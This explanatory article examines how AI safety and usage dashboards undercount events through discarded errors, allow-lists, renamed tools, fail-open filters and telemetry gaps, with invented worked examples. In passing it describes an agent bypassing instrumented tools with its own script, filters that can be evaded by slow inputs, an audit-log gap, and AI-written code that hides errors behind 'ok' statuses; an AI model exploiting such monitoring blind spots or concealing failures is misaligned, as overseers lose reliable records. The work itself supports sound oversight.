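# Verifying that AI safety and usage metrics count the events they claim to measure

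## What must happen before an event is counted?

Organisations that build or run AI systems count events such as the sessions that users start, the calls that an agent (an AI model that acts through software tools) makes to each tool, and the times a model breaks a rule. Software produces a dashboard line such as "policy violations this month: 0" by writing records of events, then moving, filtering and adding up those records. Records can go missing at any of these steps, so the line can stay at zero while violations continue. Verifying a metric means finding out whether a real event would raise the number and, if only some events would, what share of them.

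The open-source program gptme lets a language model work in a terminal. When a tool returns a very long output, gptme saves the full text to disk and gives the model a short version. Each time, it should also add a line to a ledger file showing how much text the model was spared. Bob, an autonomous AI agent that runs on gptme and blogs about its own upkeep, described the health check on that ledger in *Three Monitors That Lied To Me Today* (2026). The check always passed because it tested only whether a directory existed. On 6 May 2026 Bob looked at the contents, and a scan of 17,637 conversations found no ledger in any of them. The part of gptme that summarises large outputs called the function that saves the text but never called the function that writes to the ledger.

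*Tokens, made visible* (2026), a later post from the same project, reports that only 95 of the 17,637 conversations had used the unrecorded path, so 17,637 is not the number of lost events. The repair took two lines of code and a regression test, an automatic test that fails if the fault returns.

### Three meanings of a zero

The ledger was also new. According to *Invisible Context Savings Are a UX Bug* (Bob, 2026), gptme had no such ledger before 24 April, twelve days before the scan, and at first only the shell tool (which runs terminal commands) wrote to it. So the scan's zero probably combines three situations. Many conversations may never have contained an output long enough to shorten. In the 95 conversations, events occurred but left no line in the ledger. For shell commands before 24 April, nothing was recording events, so an empty result is a missing value and doesn't show how many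 outputs gptme had shortened. Neither post dates the 95 conversations, so some of them may also be older than the ledger.

Software tends to report all three as 0. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied eight weeks of faults in one personal-assistant agent. In one case, a backup to an external disk had failed for 60 days because the operating system, which restricts what background programs can access, was blocking it. The operating system also blocked the programs Wu ran to diagnose the failure, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis software recorded as "normal". In the same system, 67 automatic checks passed for months without running any code, because the program looked for the code in one field of a configuration file and the code was stored in another.

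The remedy in these cases is a separate output for "cannot tell". Wu's diagnostic programs now report a denied request as a separate result. Bob made a similar change to an alert on falling work quality. The alert compares an agent's recent grades with a baseline, then repeats the comparison within each category of task in case a different mix of tasks explains the fall. The software used to dismiss the alert if no category showed a fall, but with only a few sessions in each category, none could have shown one. It now dismisses an alert only when at least two categories have enough data and none of those shows the fall. If the fall persists within the categories, the alert stands. If the categories have too few sessions to judge, the software reports that the comparison is inconclusive.

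### The path of one event

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program, without permission to contact outside servers, and the agent sends a request to one anyway. Many steps must succeed before that request is included in a dashboard's count.

Some code must first be in a position to record the request. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that maintains open standards for operational data, says that an application's own code must emit the signals that people later examine. Engineers call this instrumentation. For a network request, it might be inside the tool the agent uses to open web pages. If the agent instead sends the request from a script it wrote, the request bypasses the instrumented tool and is never recorded.

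The code then has to record the event. It can write a log, which OpenTelemetry's *Logs* defines as a text record with a timestamp. It can add to a transcript, the stored record of the AI system's messages, reasoning and tool calls in one session. Or it can increase a counter, a number that goes up by one for each event. The documentation of Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, defines a counter as a value that can only increase or reset to zero when the program restarts. If the write fails and the program ignores the error, the event is lost and nobody learns of it.

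Counters take little storage, but a counter at 53 looks the same whichever 53 requests produced it, so nobody can check later how many of them were really unauthorised. He and Yu (2026) prove in *Agent-Native Telemetry* that a summary can answer every possible yes-or-no question about a stream of records only if any two different streams produce different summaries. A summary that discards information can't meet that condition. A team that may want to reclassify its events therefore needs to keep the logs or transcripts as well.

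Next, software sends the record to a central collector, filters it and stores it. The filter may be an allow-list, which keeps only records of listed event types and drops the record of any other request. Together, the software that writes, sends, filters, stores and adds up records is called the logging pipeline.

He and Yu have tried to make the middle of this chain provable. In their design, the software groups records into batches, numbers the records in order, signs each batch and links it to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint. An independent channel keeps track of the highest number so far. A query over some period counts as complete only if every signature is valid, the chain of fingerprints is unbroken, no number is missing, the software can resolve the format of the records, and the last number matches the one from the independent channel. If all of that holds and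 the query finds nothing, then by their theorem no matching event "was observed and accepted by trusted instrumentation". Otherwise, the result carries a label such as "gap" or "truncated". This is a real improvement on a bare zero, but the guarantee begins only when a record enters the pipeline. He and Yu exclude activity that no instrument observed and events that the application failed to hand over, so a query could count as complete and still miss the agent's home-made script.

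Once the record is in storage, a monitor has to flag it. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads records of an AI system's activity and picks out concerning cases. A person then classifies the flagged case, for example as a violation or as a permitted request that only looked odd. Finally, a query counts the confirmed violations for some period. The dashboard's count can still leave out a confirmed violation, for example if the reviewer files it under "sandbox escape" and the query searches for "network violation".

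### From stages to a number

Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that the measurement reaches, and it is easy to compute against the wrong total. Another of Bob's checks tested whether every script that starts the agent switched off a troublesome feature, and it reported "3/3" for as long as it ran. The three scripts on its list did switch the feature off, but they only passed work on to a fourth script that the list omitted. Other programs called that fourth script directly, without the protection.

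Recall is the share of real events in the covered activity that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real events. Neither can be calculated from the flag rate alone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that allows or blocks AI agents' actions, and it warns that allow and block rates are not estimates of error rates, which require examples with known labels or an independently judged sample. A guardrail that blocks 1% of requests may be catching every violation, or it may be blocking only harmless requests and missing every violation.

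With these terms the path of an event becomes a product:

expected count = events × coverage × delivery × recall × share kept by later filters

Delivery is the share of records that remain after sending, filtering and storage. The reviewer's classification and the conditions in the final query then filter the records further. Suppose 200 unauthorised requests occur in a month (all the numbers here are invented).

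| Stage | Rate | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that occur | | 200 |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 180 |
| Delivery | 0.98 | 176.4 |
| Recall of the monitor | 0.6 | 105.8 |
| Kept by reviewers and query | 0.5 | 52.9 |

The dashboard shows about 53. The share of real events that pass every stage, here about 26%, is the end-to-end detection rate. Roughly three in four events are missing, even though no single stage looks disastrous. A team can also use the product of the rates to decide which stage to improve. Perfect delivery would add about one event, while raising recall from 0.6 to 0.9 would add about 26. If any rate is zero, the total is zero. The formula gives an average, so the count in a particular month will vary around it. The statistical bounds on a count of zero depend on the same rates.

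Coverage in the formula is the share of events that fall inside the measured activity, which equals the share of activity measured only if events are spread evenly. If a team records 90% of sessions but half of the unauthorised requests happen in the other 10%, coverage is 0.5 and the dashboard shows about 29.

Each rate must also be measured on the events that survived the previous stage. Suppose that 100 of the 200 requests happen in short sessions, where the monitor catches 90%, and the other 100 happen in long sessions, where it catches 30%. Its average recall is 0.6. If the pipeline then loses half of the records from long sessions and none from short ones, overall delivery is 0.75. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 90 flagged requests. The true count is 105, with 90 from short sessions and 15 from long ones, because the monitor would have missed most of the lost records.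 Recall among the records that arrived was 0.7. For the same reason, recall measured on a clean test set can be too high or too low for the records that actually arrive.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which push the count up, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the stages work. In the example with 200 requests, the monitor flags about 106 of the real events. If it also flags 94 harmless requests, a dashboard of raw flags shows 200, which matches the true number of events even though 94 of them are missing and precision is only 53%.

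### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a failing system as showing evaluation blindness, with respect to a given measurement, if the measurement's values cannot be told apart (within some tolerance) from those it gives when the system works, and no other signal in use reveals the difference. The paper calls the blindness structural if nothing that anyone could compute from the available signals would reveal the failure. It is incidental if some check would reveal the failure but nobody has put that check in place, as when a company never sets up a search for personal data in a model's outputs.

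The empty ledger was incidental in this sense, because the saved texts were on disk and comparing them with the ledger would have exposed the fault on the first day.

The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a software library for training language models by reinforcement learning. The code miscalculated a correction term, but the training curves looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. Yet Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios behind that term as a way to detect the bug, and a team could presumably run that audit during training. The classification therefore depends largely on which signals count as available. For most teams, it is more useful to ask whether a missing check would have caught the failure. Bajaj judges that one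 would have caught most of the evaluation, model drift and integration failures in the collection.

The collection holds 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and company post-mortems. Bajaj labels 19 of them, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and that an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure. The 53% is not a sound estimate of the share of AI failures that monitoring misses, because five of the 19 are failures in the measuring equipment itself, a class Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that class, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

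The labels are also uncertain. Bajaj, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, assigned all of them. A second annotator agreed on 20 out of 20 incidents, but worked from the definitions of the failure classes, so the agreement covers the type of failure and not the "silent" label. The paper opens with *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which a lawyer filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, as an example of a failure without a signal, but the dataset labels the same case "delayed".

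Even with better labelling, the way incidents enter such a collection would bias the share that are silent. Bajaj's collection includes only incidents that did documented harm and reached the public record. This inflates the silent share by leaving out most faults that set off an alarm and wasted only ten minutes, but also deflates it by excluding faults that nobody has ever noticed. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, argues that silent failures are systematically scarce in issue trackers and post-mortems because most deployments cannot detect them. The size of each effect is unknown. All 22 incidents in Wu's study were silent because Wu included only silent ones. Calculating a base rate would require a defined population of systems and a count of all their failures over some period, including unreported ones.

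## How do discarded errors turn into zeros?

Any step on the path from an event to a dashboard can fail. A disk may be full, a server may take too long to answer, or a reply may arrive in a form the program can't read. In most modern programming languages, the failed operation then raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program. If no code responds to it, the program stops with an error message. To prevent that, a programmer can write a handler, a block of code that catches the exception and runs in place of the interrupted work. A good handler might retry the operation or pass the problem on to the code that requested it. But a handler can also do nothing, and the program then carries on as if the operation had worked. In languages without exceptions, such as C, a failed operation returns an error code, and a programmer discards the error by not checking that code.

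Discarding an error can be harmless, as when a program fails to delete a temporary file that nobody will read. It is riskier in measurement code, which still has to return a value after the failure, and 0 is the easiest one to write.

### A monitor that returns 0

Suppose a company runs a monitor over 10,000 transcripts a day. The monitor asks a language model to rate each transcript from 0 (harmless) to 100 (a clear violation) and flags every transcript that scores 70 or more. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

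```
function score(transcript):
    try:
        reply = ask_model("Rate this from 0 to 100", transcript)
        return to_number(reply)
    on any error:
        return 0

flagged = 0
for each transcript from today:
    if score(transcript) >= 70:
        flagged = flagged + 1
show flagged
```

The model normally replies with a bare number such as "85", which `to_number` converts from text to a number. Then the company switches to a newer model, which replies "Score: 85". `to_number` can't convert text that contains a word, so it raises an exception and the handler returns 0. This happens for all 10,000 replies, so the dashboard shows "0 flagged", as it would on a day without violations.

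The programmer had a decent reason to write the handler, since without it one garbled reply would stop the whole run. The mistake is returning 0, which already means "harmless" on this scale, so the program records a missing value as if it were a measurement.

A partial failure is harder to notice. Suppose the new model still gives a bare number for harmless transcripts but adds a sentence of explanation whenever it finds a violation. If 50 of the 10,000 transcripts contain violations, only 0.5% of the replies are unreadable, and the dashboard still shows zero. An engineer who checked the failure rate might well dismiss 0.5% as noise.

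The repair is to give the function a third possible result:

```
function classify(transcript):
    try:
        reply = ask_model("Rate this from 0 to 100", transcript)
        value = to_number(reply)
    on timeout, lost connection or unreadable number:
        return "unscored"
    if value < 0 or value > 100:
        return "unscored"
    if value >= 70:
        return "flagged"
    return "clear"
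```

After the same format change, the dashboard shows 0 flagged, 0 clear and 10,000 unscored. The new handler also catches only the errors the programmer expected. If someone misspells a variable name in this function, the program now stops instead of recording 10,000 scores of 0, as the first version would have. The program should count the transcripts separately before scoring them, so that anyone can check that the three counts add up to the total.

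The third result changes how to calculate a rate. Suppose that on another day the monitor flags 35 transcripts, clears 6,965 and leaves 3,000 unscored. It flagged 0.5% of the transcripts it scored. Dividing the 35 flags by all 10,000 transcripts gives 0.35%, but that calculation treats every unscored transcript as clear. If the monitor had scored every transcript, it would have flagged between 35 and 3,035. The upper end is very unlikely, but the case of the added explanations shows why a team can't assume that unscored transcripts resemble the scored ones.

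None of this helps if the parsing succeeds but produces the wrong value. In the personal-assistant agent that Wu studied, one parser located each piece of a model's answer by counting lines in groups of three, and the model occasionally left out a line. A parser like that can read the wrong line without raising an exception. Labelled fields are safer because the program can detect when one is missing.

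A system can also treat an error message as content. In another of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved a web server's error page in a store of material for a language model to summarise. The model wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

### Bad handlers in ordinary software

The most detailed evidence on careless error handling comes from outside AI. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 serious failures reported by users of five data storage or processing systems, most of which spread work across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access to the system. In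 92% of these, the software explicitly signalled an error that needn't have been fatal, but other code then handled it wrongly. Wrong handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

In 35% of the 48 catastrophic failures, a reviewer could have spotted the mistake without knowing the system. The handler ignored the error in 25% of the 48 (about 12 failures). In 8% (about 4), it shut down the whole cluster over an error that didn't justify it, and in 2% (about 1), it contained a reminder such as "TODO" instead of a response. The smaller percentages are very rough because they represent so few failures. 21 of the 48 failures were in HBase.

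Yuan and colleagues count a handler that only writes a log message as ignoring the error. The software had logged the ignored error in all but one of these cases, so logging a failure isn't always enough. In one case, HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large. An exception interrupted the split after HBase had deleted the record of the old section but before it had created the new ones. The handler wrote "split failed" to the log and carried on, and users lost data. The developers fixed it by making the handler retry the split. Wu had a similar case in which a component couldn't find a configuration file and switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. The component logged the switch, but nobody read the log line.

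The 92% figure doesn't measure the share of false zeros that come from discarded errors. The sample came from issue trackers, which *FailureAtlas* argues contain few silent failures. Of the 44 sampled failures that produced an incorrect result, only one was catastrophic. The study also left out all the errors that programs had handled correctly, so it can't show how often error handlers fail. The figure is also higher than in older work. A study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, attributed 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact failures between 1986 and 1989 to incorrect error recovery.

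Their checking tool, Aspirator, gives a better idea of how common the simplest mistakes are. It scans a program's code without running it and looks for handlers that are empty, only write to a log, contain a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment, or catch a broad class of errors and then shut the system down. The team ran it on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, meaning cases whose consequences the team couldn't determine, and raised 115 false alarms. Ignored exceptions made up 455 of the 500 genuine findings. The team reported 171 cases to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

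The 500 findings amount to about 1.4% of the handlers, which probably underestimates the problem in measuring code. Aspirator would not flag the monitor in the example above, because its handler contains `return 0` and so doesn't count as empty under Aspirator's rules. A search for empty handlers will miss those that supply a believable default value, which are the kind most likely to produce a false zero.

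Programmers often leave handlers empty because they think the error is impossible. One HBase handler contained only the comment "Will never happen", although a very large timestamp could have caused the exception. Sometimes programmers add an empty handler only to make the code compile, because a Java program won't compile if certain exceptions have no handler. Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers they had written for this reason.

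### Ignored exceptions in AI-written code

AI tools that write the code for a monitor may discard errors more often than people do. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Developers train coding models partly on human ratings, and raters may give a lower rating to a program that crashes than to one that finishes with a wrong result. This training would reward code that hides its errors. Parris gives the example of a function that tries to save data and returns the status "ok" whether or not the save worked.

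To measure the pattern, Parris built a scanner for such code and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI tools and 955 human-written files, matched for programming language and size. The AI-attributed files failed the check for suppressed exceptions 263 times and the human files 185 times. The scanner reported 415 high-severity findings of all kinds in the AI-attributed files and 231 in the human files, a ratio of 1.8. The difference was in the same direction in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. The two groups did about equally well on several other checks, and the human files did worse on the check for unsupervised background tasks.

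These results are suggestive but not strong. The matching didn't account for the code's purpose, and code that calls many outside services needs more handlers whoever writes it. A few files can also skew the totals. In an earlier pilot with 100 TypeScript files in each group, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the human group's 32 high-severity findings. Parris also warns that some flagged patterns are intentional. The comparison doesn't test the proposed cause either. That would take an experiment on the same model before and after training on human ratings, which he lists as future work.

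*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points the other way, at least for test code. It compared pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) made with and without coding agents. Among pull requests that added new tests, those made with agents had fewer instances of a recognised warning sign in how tests catch and throw exceptions (regression coefficient −0.458, p = 0.011 after correction for multiple comparisons). Both findings can be right, because catching an exception in a test is different from suppressing one in a running service. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that AI tools suppress somewhat more errors in working code. The 185 failures in the human files are still reason enough to check every handler in a measurement pipeline, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

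Asking a second AI model to do the checking may not work. Parris's scanner failed three files from one company's system on 22 checks in total. When he gave the same files to a language model for review, it passed 17 of those checks. He concludes that the model overlooks the same faults that AI tools introduce. But no human judged the disputed checks, so some of the 17 could be false alarms from the scanner.

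### When the filter itself is down

When a program that checks for harmful activity breaks down, it can either fail open, which lets activity continue as if the check had passed, or fail closed, which stops the activity and reports the error. The first version of the example monitor fails open because it counts every transcript it can't score as harmless.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, fails open in this sense. It runs each prompt and reply through a content filter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or doesn't finish in time, the customer still receives a reply, unfiltered. The reply has HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, and gives an ordinary reason for why the model stopped writing. The `content_filter_results` field contains an error with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents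 are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error.

A developer who doesn't check can easily get a false count. When the filter blocks a prompt, the service returns status 400, and when it blocks a reply, the service gives `content_filter` as the reason for stopping. A dashboard that counts these two signals will show zero while the filter is down. If the outage covers only part of the reporting period, the total looks normal. For example, if the filter usually blocks 100 replies a day and is down for three days in a 30-day month, the dashboard shows 2,700 instead of 3,000. A manager might take the 10% fall as a sign that users are behaving better.

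Checking for the error can fail too. On a related page, Microsoft describes the same behaviour but spells the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Code that looks for one spelling when the service sends the other will never find an error, so its count of filter outages would be zero even if the filter had failed.

It is safer to count a reply as clear only if there is evidence that the filter ran, and to treat every other reply as unscored. In the sample response in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, a checked reply has an entry for each category of harm. The entry for violence, for example, gives the severity as "safe" and shows that the filter blocked nothing. If a program looked for these entries under a misspelled field name, every reply would be unscored, and the team would probably notice on the first day. The rule depends on the version of the service's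 interface, because some responses contain no details about filtering when a reply passes.

### Carrying on without hiding the failure

There is a good case for failing open, especially in logging. If a chat service stops whenever its log server is unreachable, a logging fault takes the service away from every user. The opposite policy can also shut down a whole cluster, as handlers did in 8% of the catastrophic failures. In one of these, Yuan and colleagues found that an HDFS handler was supposed to shut down a storage machine if it was running the wrong version of the software, but the handler caught every kind of exception. When a brief glitch in the central server caused another kind of exception on every storage machine, all of them shut down.

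This argument justifies keeping the service running, but not recording the failed check as a pass. A chat service can deliver a reply that the filter didn't check and still add one to a count of unfiltered replies. That count shouldn't be sent through the part that failed. If the log server is down, for instance, the program can keep a counter in its own memory for a separate monitoring system to read. Someone also has to receive an alert when the count rises, or it will go unread like the log line in Wu's system.

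Failing closed makes more sense when a check decides whether an AI agent can take an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records. If the check can't reach a verdict, the software can hold the action until a person has reviewed it, so an outage causes some delay. Parris applies this view to his own scanner, saying that an "UNKNOWN" result in critical code should count as a conditional fail until someone has verified it. Failing open is also easier to exploit. If a filter lets everything through when it reaches a time limit, anyone can bypass it with an input that slows it down enough.

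### An error is not a zero

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to evaluating language models. Their testbed compares models on the applications of their employer, the software company EPAM Systems. When it can't compute a metric, it reports an error, never a zero. In a trial run of a chatbot, for example, some metrics needed a second model to act as judge, and nobody had set one up, so the testbed listed those metrics as errors. When it has incomplete records of how much text a model processed, it shows a warning instead of a cost of zero.

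The team adopted rules like this because its own tests had misled it. One application translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and the testbed checks the translation in small units. During one outage, the software couldn't reach a provider and recorded 109 units as "FAILED" (a full run covers 216). The testbed now records such units as "INCONCLUSIVE".

In this case the discarded error made the failure count too high, but on a safety dashboard it usually makes the violation count too low. The direction of the miscount depends on the default value the programmer chose. A monitor that treats a missing score as harmless undercounts violations, and evaluation software that stores ungraded episodes as failures understates what the model can do.

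A default can even be a perfect score. Grynets and colleagues measured how closely the printed output of the translated code matched Oracle's, and their formula gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 units, so a translation that did nothing scored 1.0 on those. An empty translation beat the real agent on every headline metric the team had published up to then. They now use a metric as a headline only if it scores an agent that does nothing below a reference agent.

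A separate label for inconclusive results can hide real failures. Suppose an agent writes code that uses up all the memory of the test database. The database crashes, the software records "INCONCLUSIVE", and a failure that the agent caused is not counted as one. Grynets and colleagues argue that a fault in the measuring equipment can look like any fault in the system under test, but never the reverse, so they rule out the equipment first. The crashed database is a counterexample, because the agent's fault looks like an equipment fault. Their procedure can still distinguish the two, since it calls for rerunning inconclusive units and checking whether a fault appears without the model. If the database crashes again on the agent's code and runs normally without it, the unit counts as a failure.

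## Which events do allow-lists and filters leave out?

Besides the records lost to faults, many pipelines remove some on purpose. O11y Workshops' *Lab 6*, part of a training course on Prometheus, lists saving money as a reason to store only some of the numbers a program produces. Privacy is another reason, since the record of an AI agent's work can contain passwords or a customer's private text.

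Metrics can also leave out a detail because recording it as a label would create too many series of numbers. A monitoring database attaches labels to a counter, such as the name of the tool and the user's team, and stores a separate series for each combination of label values. With 50 tools and 20 teams, one counter can become 1,000 series, a number engineers call the counter's cardinality. A label with a new value for every prompt would make cardinality grow without limit. For this reason, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which can send usage records to a customer's own monitoring system, never attaches prompt identifiers to its metrics.

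Filters built for these purposes can also remove events their authors never thought about. An allow-list removes any new or renamed event.

### A renamed tool

Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second AI agent that does the work and reports back. It starts the subagent by calling a tool. The record of such a call used to name the tool "Task", but Anthropic changed the name to "Agent" in version 2.1.63. Suppose a company counts tool calls like this:

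```
allowed = ["Bash", "Read", "Edit", "Write", "Task"]

for each tool call:
    if call.name is in allowed:
        count[call.name] = count[call.name] + 1
```

The code has no instruction for a name outside the list, so it skips the call and moves on to the next one. Suppose also that the company's developers start 1,000 subagents a week, spread evenly over their machines, and that the machines receive the new version gradually. (These numbers are invented.)

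| Week | Machines upgraded | Real calls | Calls counted as "Task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

This gradual decline looks like developers losing interest in subagents, so it is less likely to raise suspicion than a sudden drop to zero. No error message appears, because the filter is meant to skip names that aren't on its list.

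An engineer who suspects a rename could easily miss it by checking the list of available tools that Claude Code gives at the start of a session, because that list still contains "Task". Only the record of an actual call shows the new name, "Agent". Replacing "Task" with "Agent" in the filter in week 2 would drop the 600 calls from machines with the old version, so the filter needs both names until the last machine has upgraded.

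A completely new tool is even harder to notice. If a release adds a tool for sending email, the dashboard looks the same as it did the week before.

### Filters in common monitoring software

Prometheus regularly fetches, or scrapes, numbers from running programs. Grafana Labs' *How relabeling in Prometheus works* (2022) describes three points where a team's rules can remove data. Before a scrape, rules can exclude whole programs. After it, they select which series Prometheus stores, and a last set can remove series before Prometheus sends them to another database. The *Relabeling cookbook* explains the two actions that remove series. `drop` removes everything that matches a pattern, and `keep` removes everything that doesn't, so a `keep` rule is an allow-list.

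Without such rules, Prometheus stores whatever it scrapes. When rules exclude a program, Prometheus keeps it in an in-memory list of excluded programs, which has no length limit by default. For series, Prometheus records at each scrape how many samples the program exposed (`scrape_samples_scraped`) and how many remained after filtering (`scrape_samples_post_metric_relabeling`). The difference shows how many samples the rules removed, but not which ones.

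Prometheus also has optional limits, such as a maximum length for label values. If one value is too long, Prometheus treats the entire scrape as failed, and the team loses every number from that program for that moment. The failed scrape can trigger an alert, but a `keep` rule that removes a renamed series causes no failure because the rule is working as intended.

The OpenTelemetry Collector is a program that receives records from many sources, processes them and passes them on. According to OpenTelemetry's *filterprocessor* (2025), its filter processor drops any record that meets at least one of the conditions a team has written, so it works as a block-list, a list of what to remove. It can also work as an allow-list. OpenTelemetry's *Transforming telemetry* gives an example that keeps data from three named services and drops the rest. If the team launched a fourth service, its data would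 be dropped until someone added the service to the list.

When the filter processor can't evaluate a condition, it can wrongly drop data or wrongly keep it. By default, it returns an error and the Collector drops the data it was processing. In the recommended mode, `ignore`, the processor logs the error and goes on to the next condition. This prevents the error from lowering the count, but a faulty condition that was supposed to remove passwords would let them through.

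The Collector counts what this filter removes. OpenTelemetry's *Filter Processor* lists separate counters for dropped logs, metric data points, spans (timed records of single operations) and profiles, all on by default. Each counter gives only a total, so if the filter deliberately drops a million debugging messages a day, another 1,000 lost records a week will not stand out. OpenTelemetry also labels the counters as in "development", so a later release could rename them and disable an alert that uses the old names. Canonical's *How to selectively drop telemetry using opentelemetry-collector* shows how to read the counter for data points on a running Collector. It also mentions that the Collector sends its own metrics through the pipeline by default, and that some users filter these out. Doing so would also remove the count of dropped records from the database.

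kube-state-metrics starts from the opposite default. It reports on the objects in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Users label those objects, for example with the team that owns a program, but kube-state-metrics' *Command line arguments* states that the software exposes no metrics for these labels unless the user puts them on an allow-list. A wildcard can admit every label, but the documentation warns that this severely affects performance. Leaving out a label doesn't remove the program from the overall count. It makes a query such as "programs owned by the safety team" return nothing, and none of the documented options counts the labels that the software left out.

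Allow-lists like this one need constant upkeep. Red Hat, a software company that configures kube-state-metrics for its customers, received many requests to expose more labels. In an internal planning ticket, it called vetting the requests by hand unsustainable in the long run. Metric names can also change. In version 2.0 of kube-state-metrics, Kubernetes (2021) changed the prefix `kube_hpa_` to `kube_horizontalpodautoscaler_` on every metric that had it. A Prometheus `keep` rule written for the old prefix would have removed all the renamed metrics.

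### What Claude Code records

Usage figures for AI products pass through similar filters, often with defaults the vendor chose. Claude Code sends a customer no usage records until the customer turns on the export. Even then, Anthropic explains, a settings file on employees' laptops has no effect on sessions that run in the cloud. A department with no recorded sessions may therefore be using Claude Code every day in an environment where nobody has set up the export. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a separate export, which is available only on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*.

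A query can leave out records that were successfully received. Claude Code sessions in a terminal carry the service name `claude-code`, while sessions from the Code tab of the desktop app carry `claude-code-desktop`. A dashboard that accepts only `claude-code` shows no desktop sessions, and Anthropic advises customers to add `claude-code-desktop`.

Claude Code also replaces some names by default. Customers can connect their own tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to outside software), and Claude Code records calls to tools on user-configured servers under the name "mcp_tool". A company that searches for calls to its own `delete_customer` tool therefore finds none, even if agents use it often. The calls still count toward the total, and the `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` setting restores the real names. That setting also records command text and tool inputs,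 so the company has to store more sensitive data to get the names. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that Cowork includes full details automatically. A search by tool name could therefore find calls to a tool in Cowork's records but miss them in Claude Code's.

For a safety team, choosing the right event type matters as much as choosing the right names. When Claude refuses a request, the refusal arrives as a successful response, so Claude Code logs it as an `api_refusal` event and a count of `api_error` events doesn't include it. Claude Code writes a `tool_result` event only after a tool has run. If a user or a rule blocks a dangerous command, the block appears as a `tool_decision` event, so a search for blocked commands among the tool results will always return zero. Claude Code doesn't log `internal_error` events when the customer runs the model through Amazon Bedrock,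 Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, so a zero for internal errors on those platforms is a missing value.

Updates have changed what some metrics count. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code attached an MCP server's name to every model request that followed a call to one of the server's tools. It now does so only for requests that used the tool's result, and Anthropic warns that dashboards that total these requests will "show a step down" after the upgrade. Before version 2.1.216, if the request for a user's permission itself failed, Claude Code recorded a rejection by the user. Upgrading could therefore lower the count of user rejections even if users' decisions didn't change.

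### Copilot metrics and audit logs

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works in code editors, in the terminal and on GitHub's website. GitHub's usage metrics for organisations come largely from the editors and the terminal version. They exclude Copilot Chat on GitHub.com and all use of GitHub's mobile app, so a developer who uses Copilot only through the website's chat can appear inactive.

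GitHub used to count Copilot users as active only if they had telemetry (automatic usage reporting) switched on in their editor, according to what seems to be an earlier version of its *About Copilot usage metrics*. It now also uses signals from its own servers, so a user still counts as active if a company's network blocks the editor's reports. But the breakdown by feature and the figures for lines of code stay empty for these users.

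Missing reports can distort an average. Suppose 100 people use Copilot, but GitHub receives editor reports from only 80 of them, who together accept 40,000 lines of code. The old rule divided by those 80 people, giving 40,000 / 80 = 500 lines per active user. The new rule divides by all 100, giving 40,000 / 100 = 400. The apparent fall of 20% comes from treating 20 missing values as zeros.

Companies that sell analytics based on these data can change the definition again. For example, since 19 June 2026 Swarmia has counted people who used Copilot's AI credits as active users, while its other Copilot figures still come from GitHub's usage metrics. GitHub's activity report is a useful cross-check because it does cover the website and the mobile app. But it keeps activity data for only 90 days, and GitHub warns that reports from some third-party editors may be inconsistent.

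People expect more of an audit log than of usage metrics because investigators rely on the log to establish who opened which file. In August 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security company Pistachio, disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could in some circumstances summarise a document without leaving the usual entry for it in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month, but Korman reported that the company would not notify customers or assign it a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. A customer who didn't know about the flaw might take a missing entry from before the fix as evidence that Copilot hadn't accessed a file.

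### Zero tokens and zero cost

Many companies send their requests to AI models through a gateway, a program that passes each request to a provider and tracks spending. To calculate spending, the gateway multiplies the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) by the price per token. Either number can be missing. When a reply arrives piece by piece, some providers leave out the token count unless the customer's software requests it. The gateway's price table works like an allow-list, and a newly released model may not be on it. If the code replaces a missing number with 0, the gateway records the request as free.

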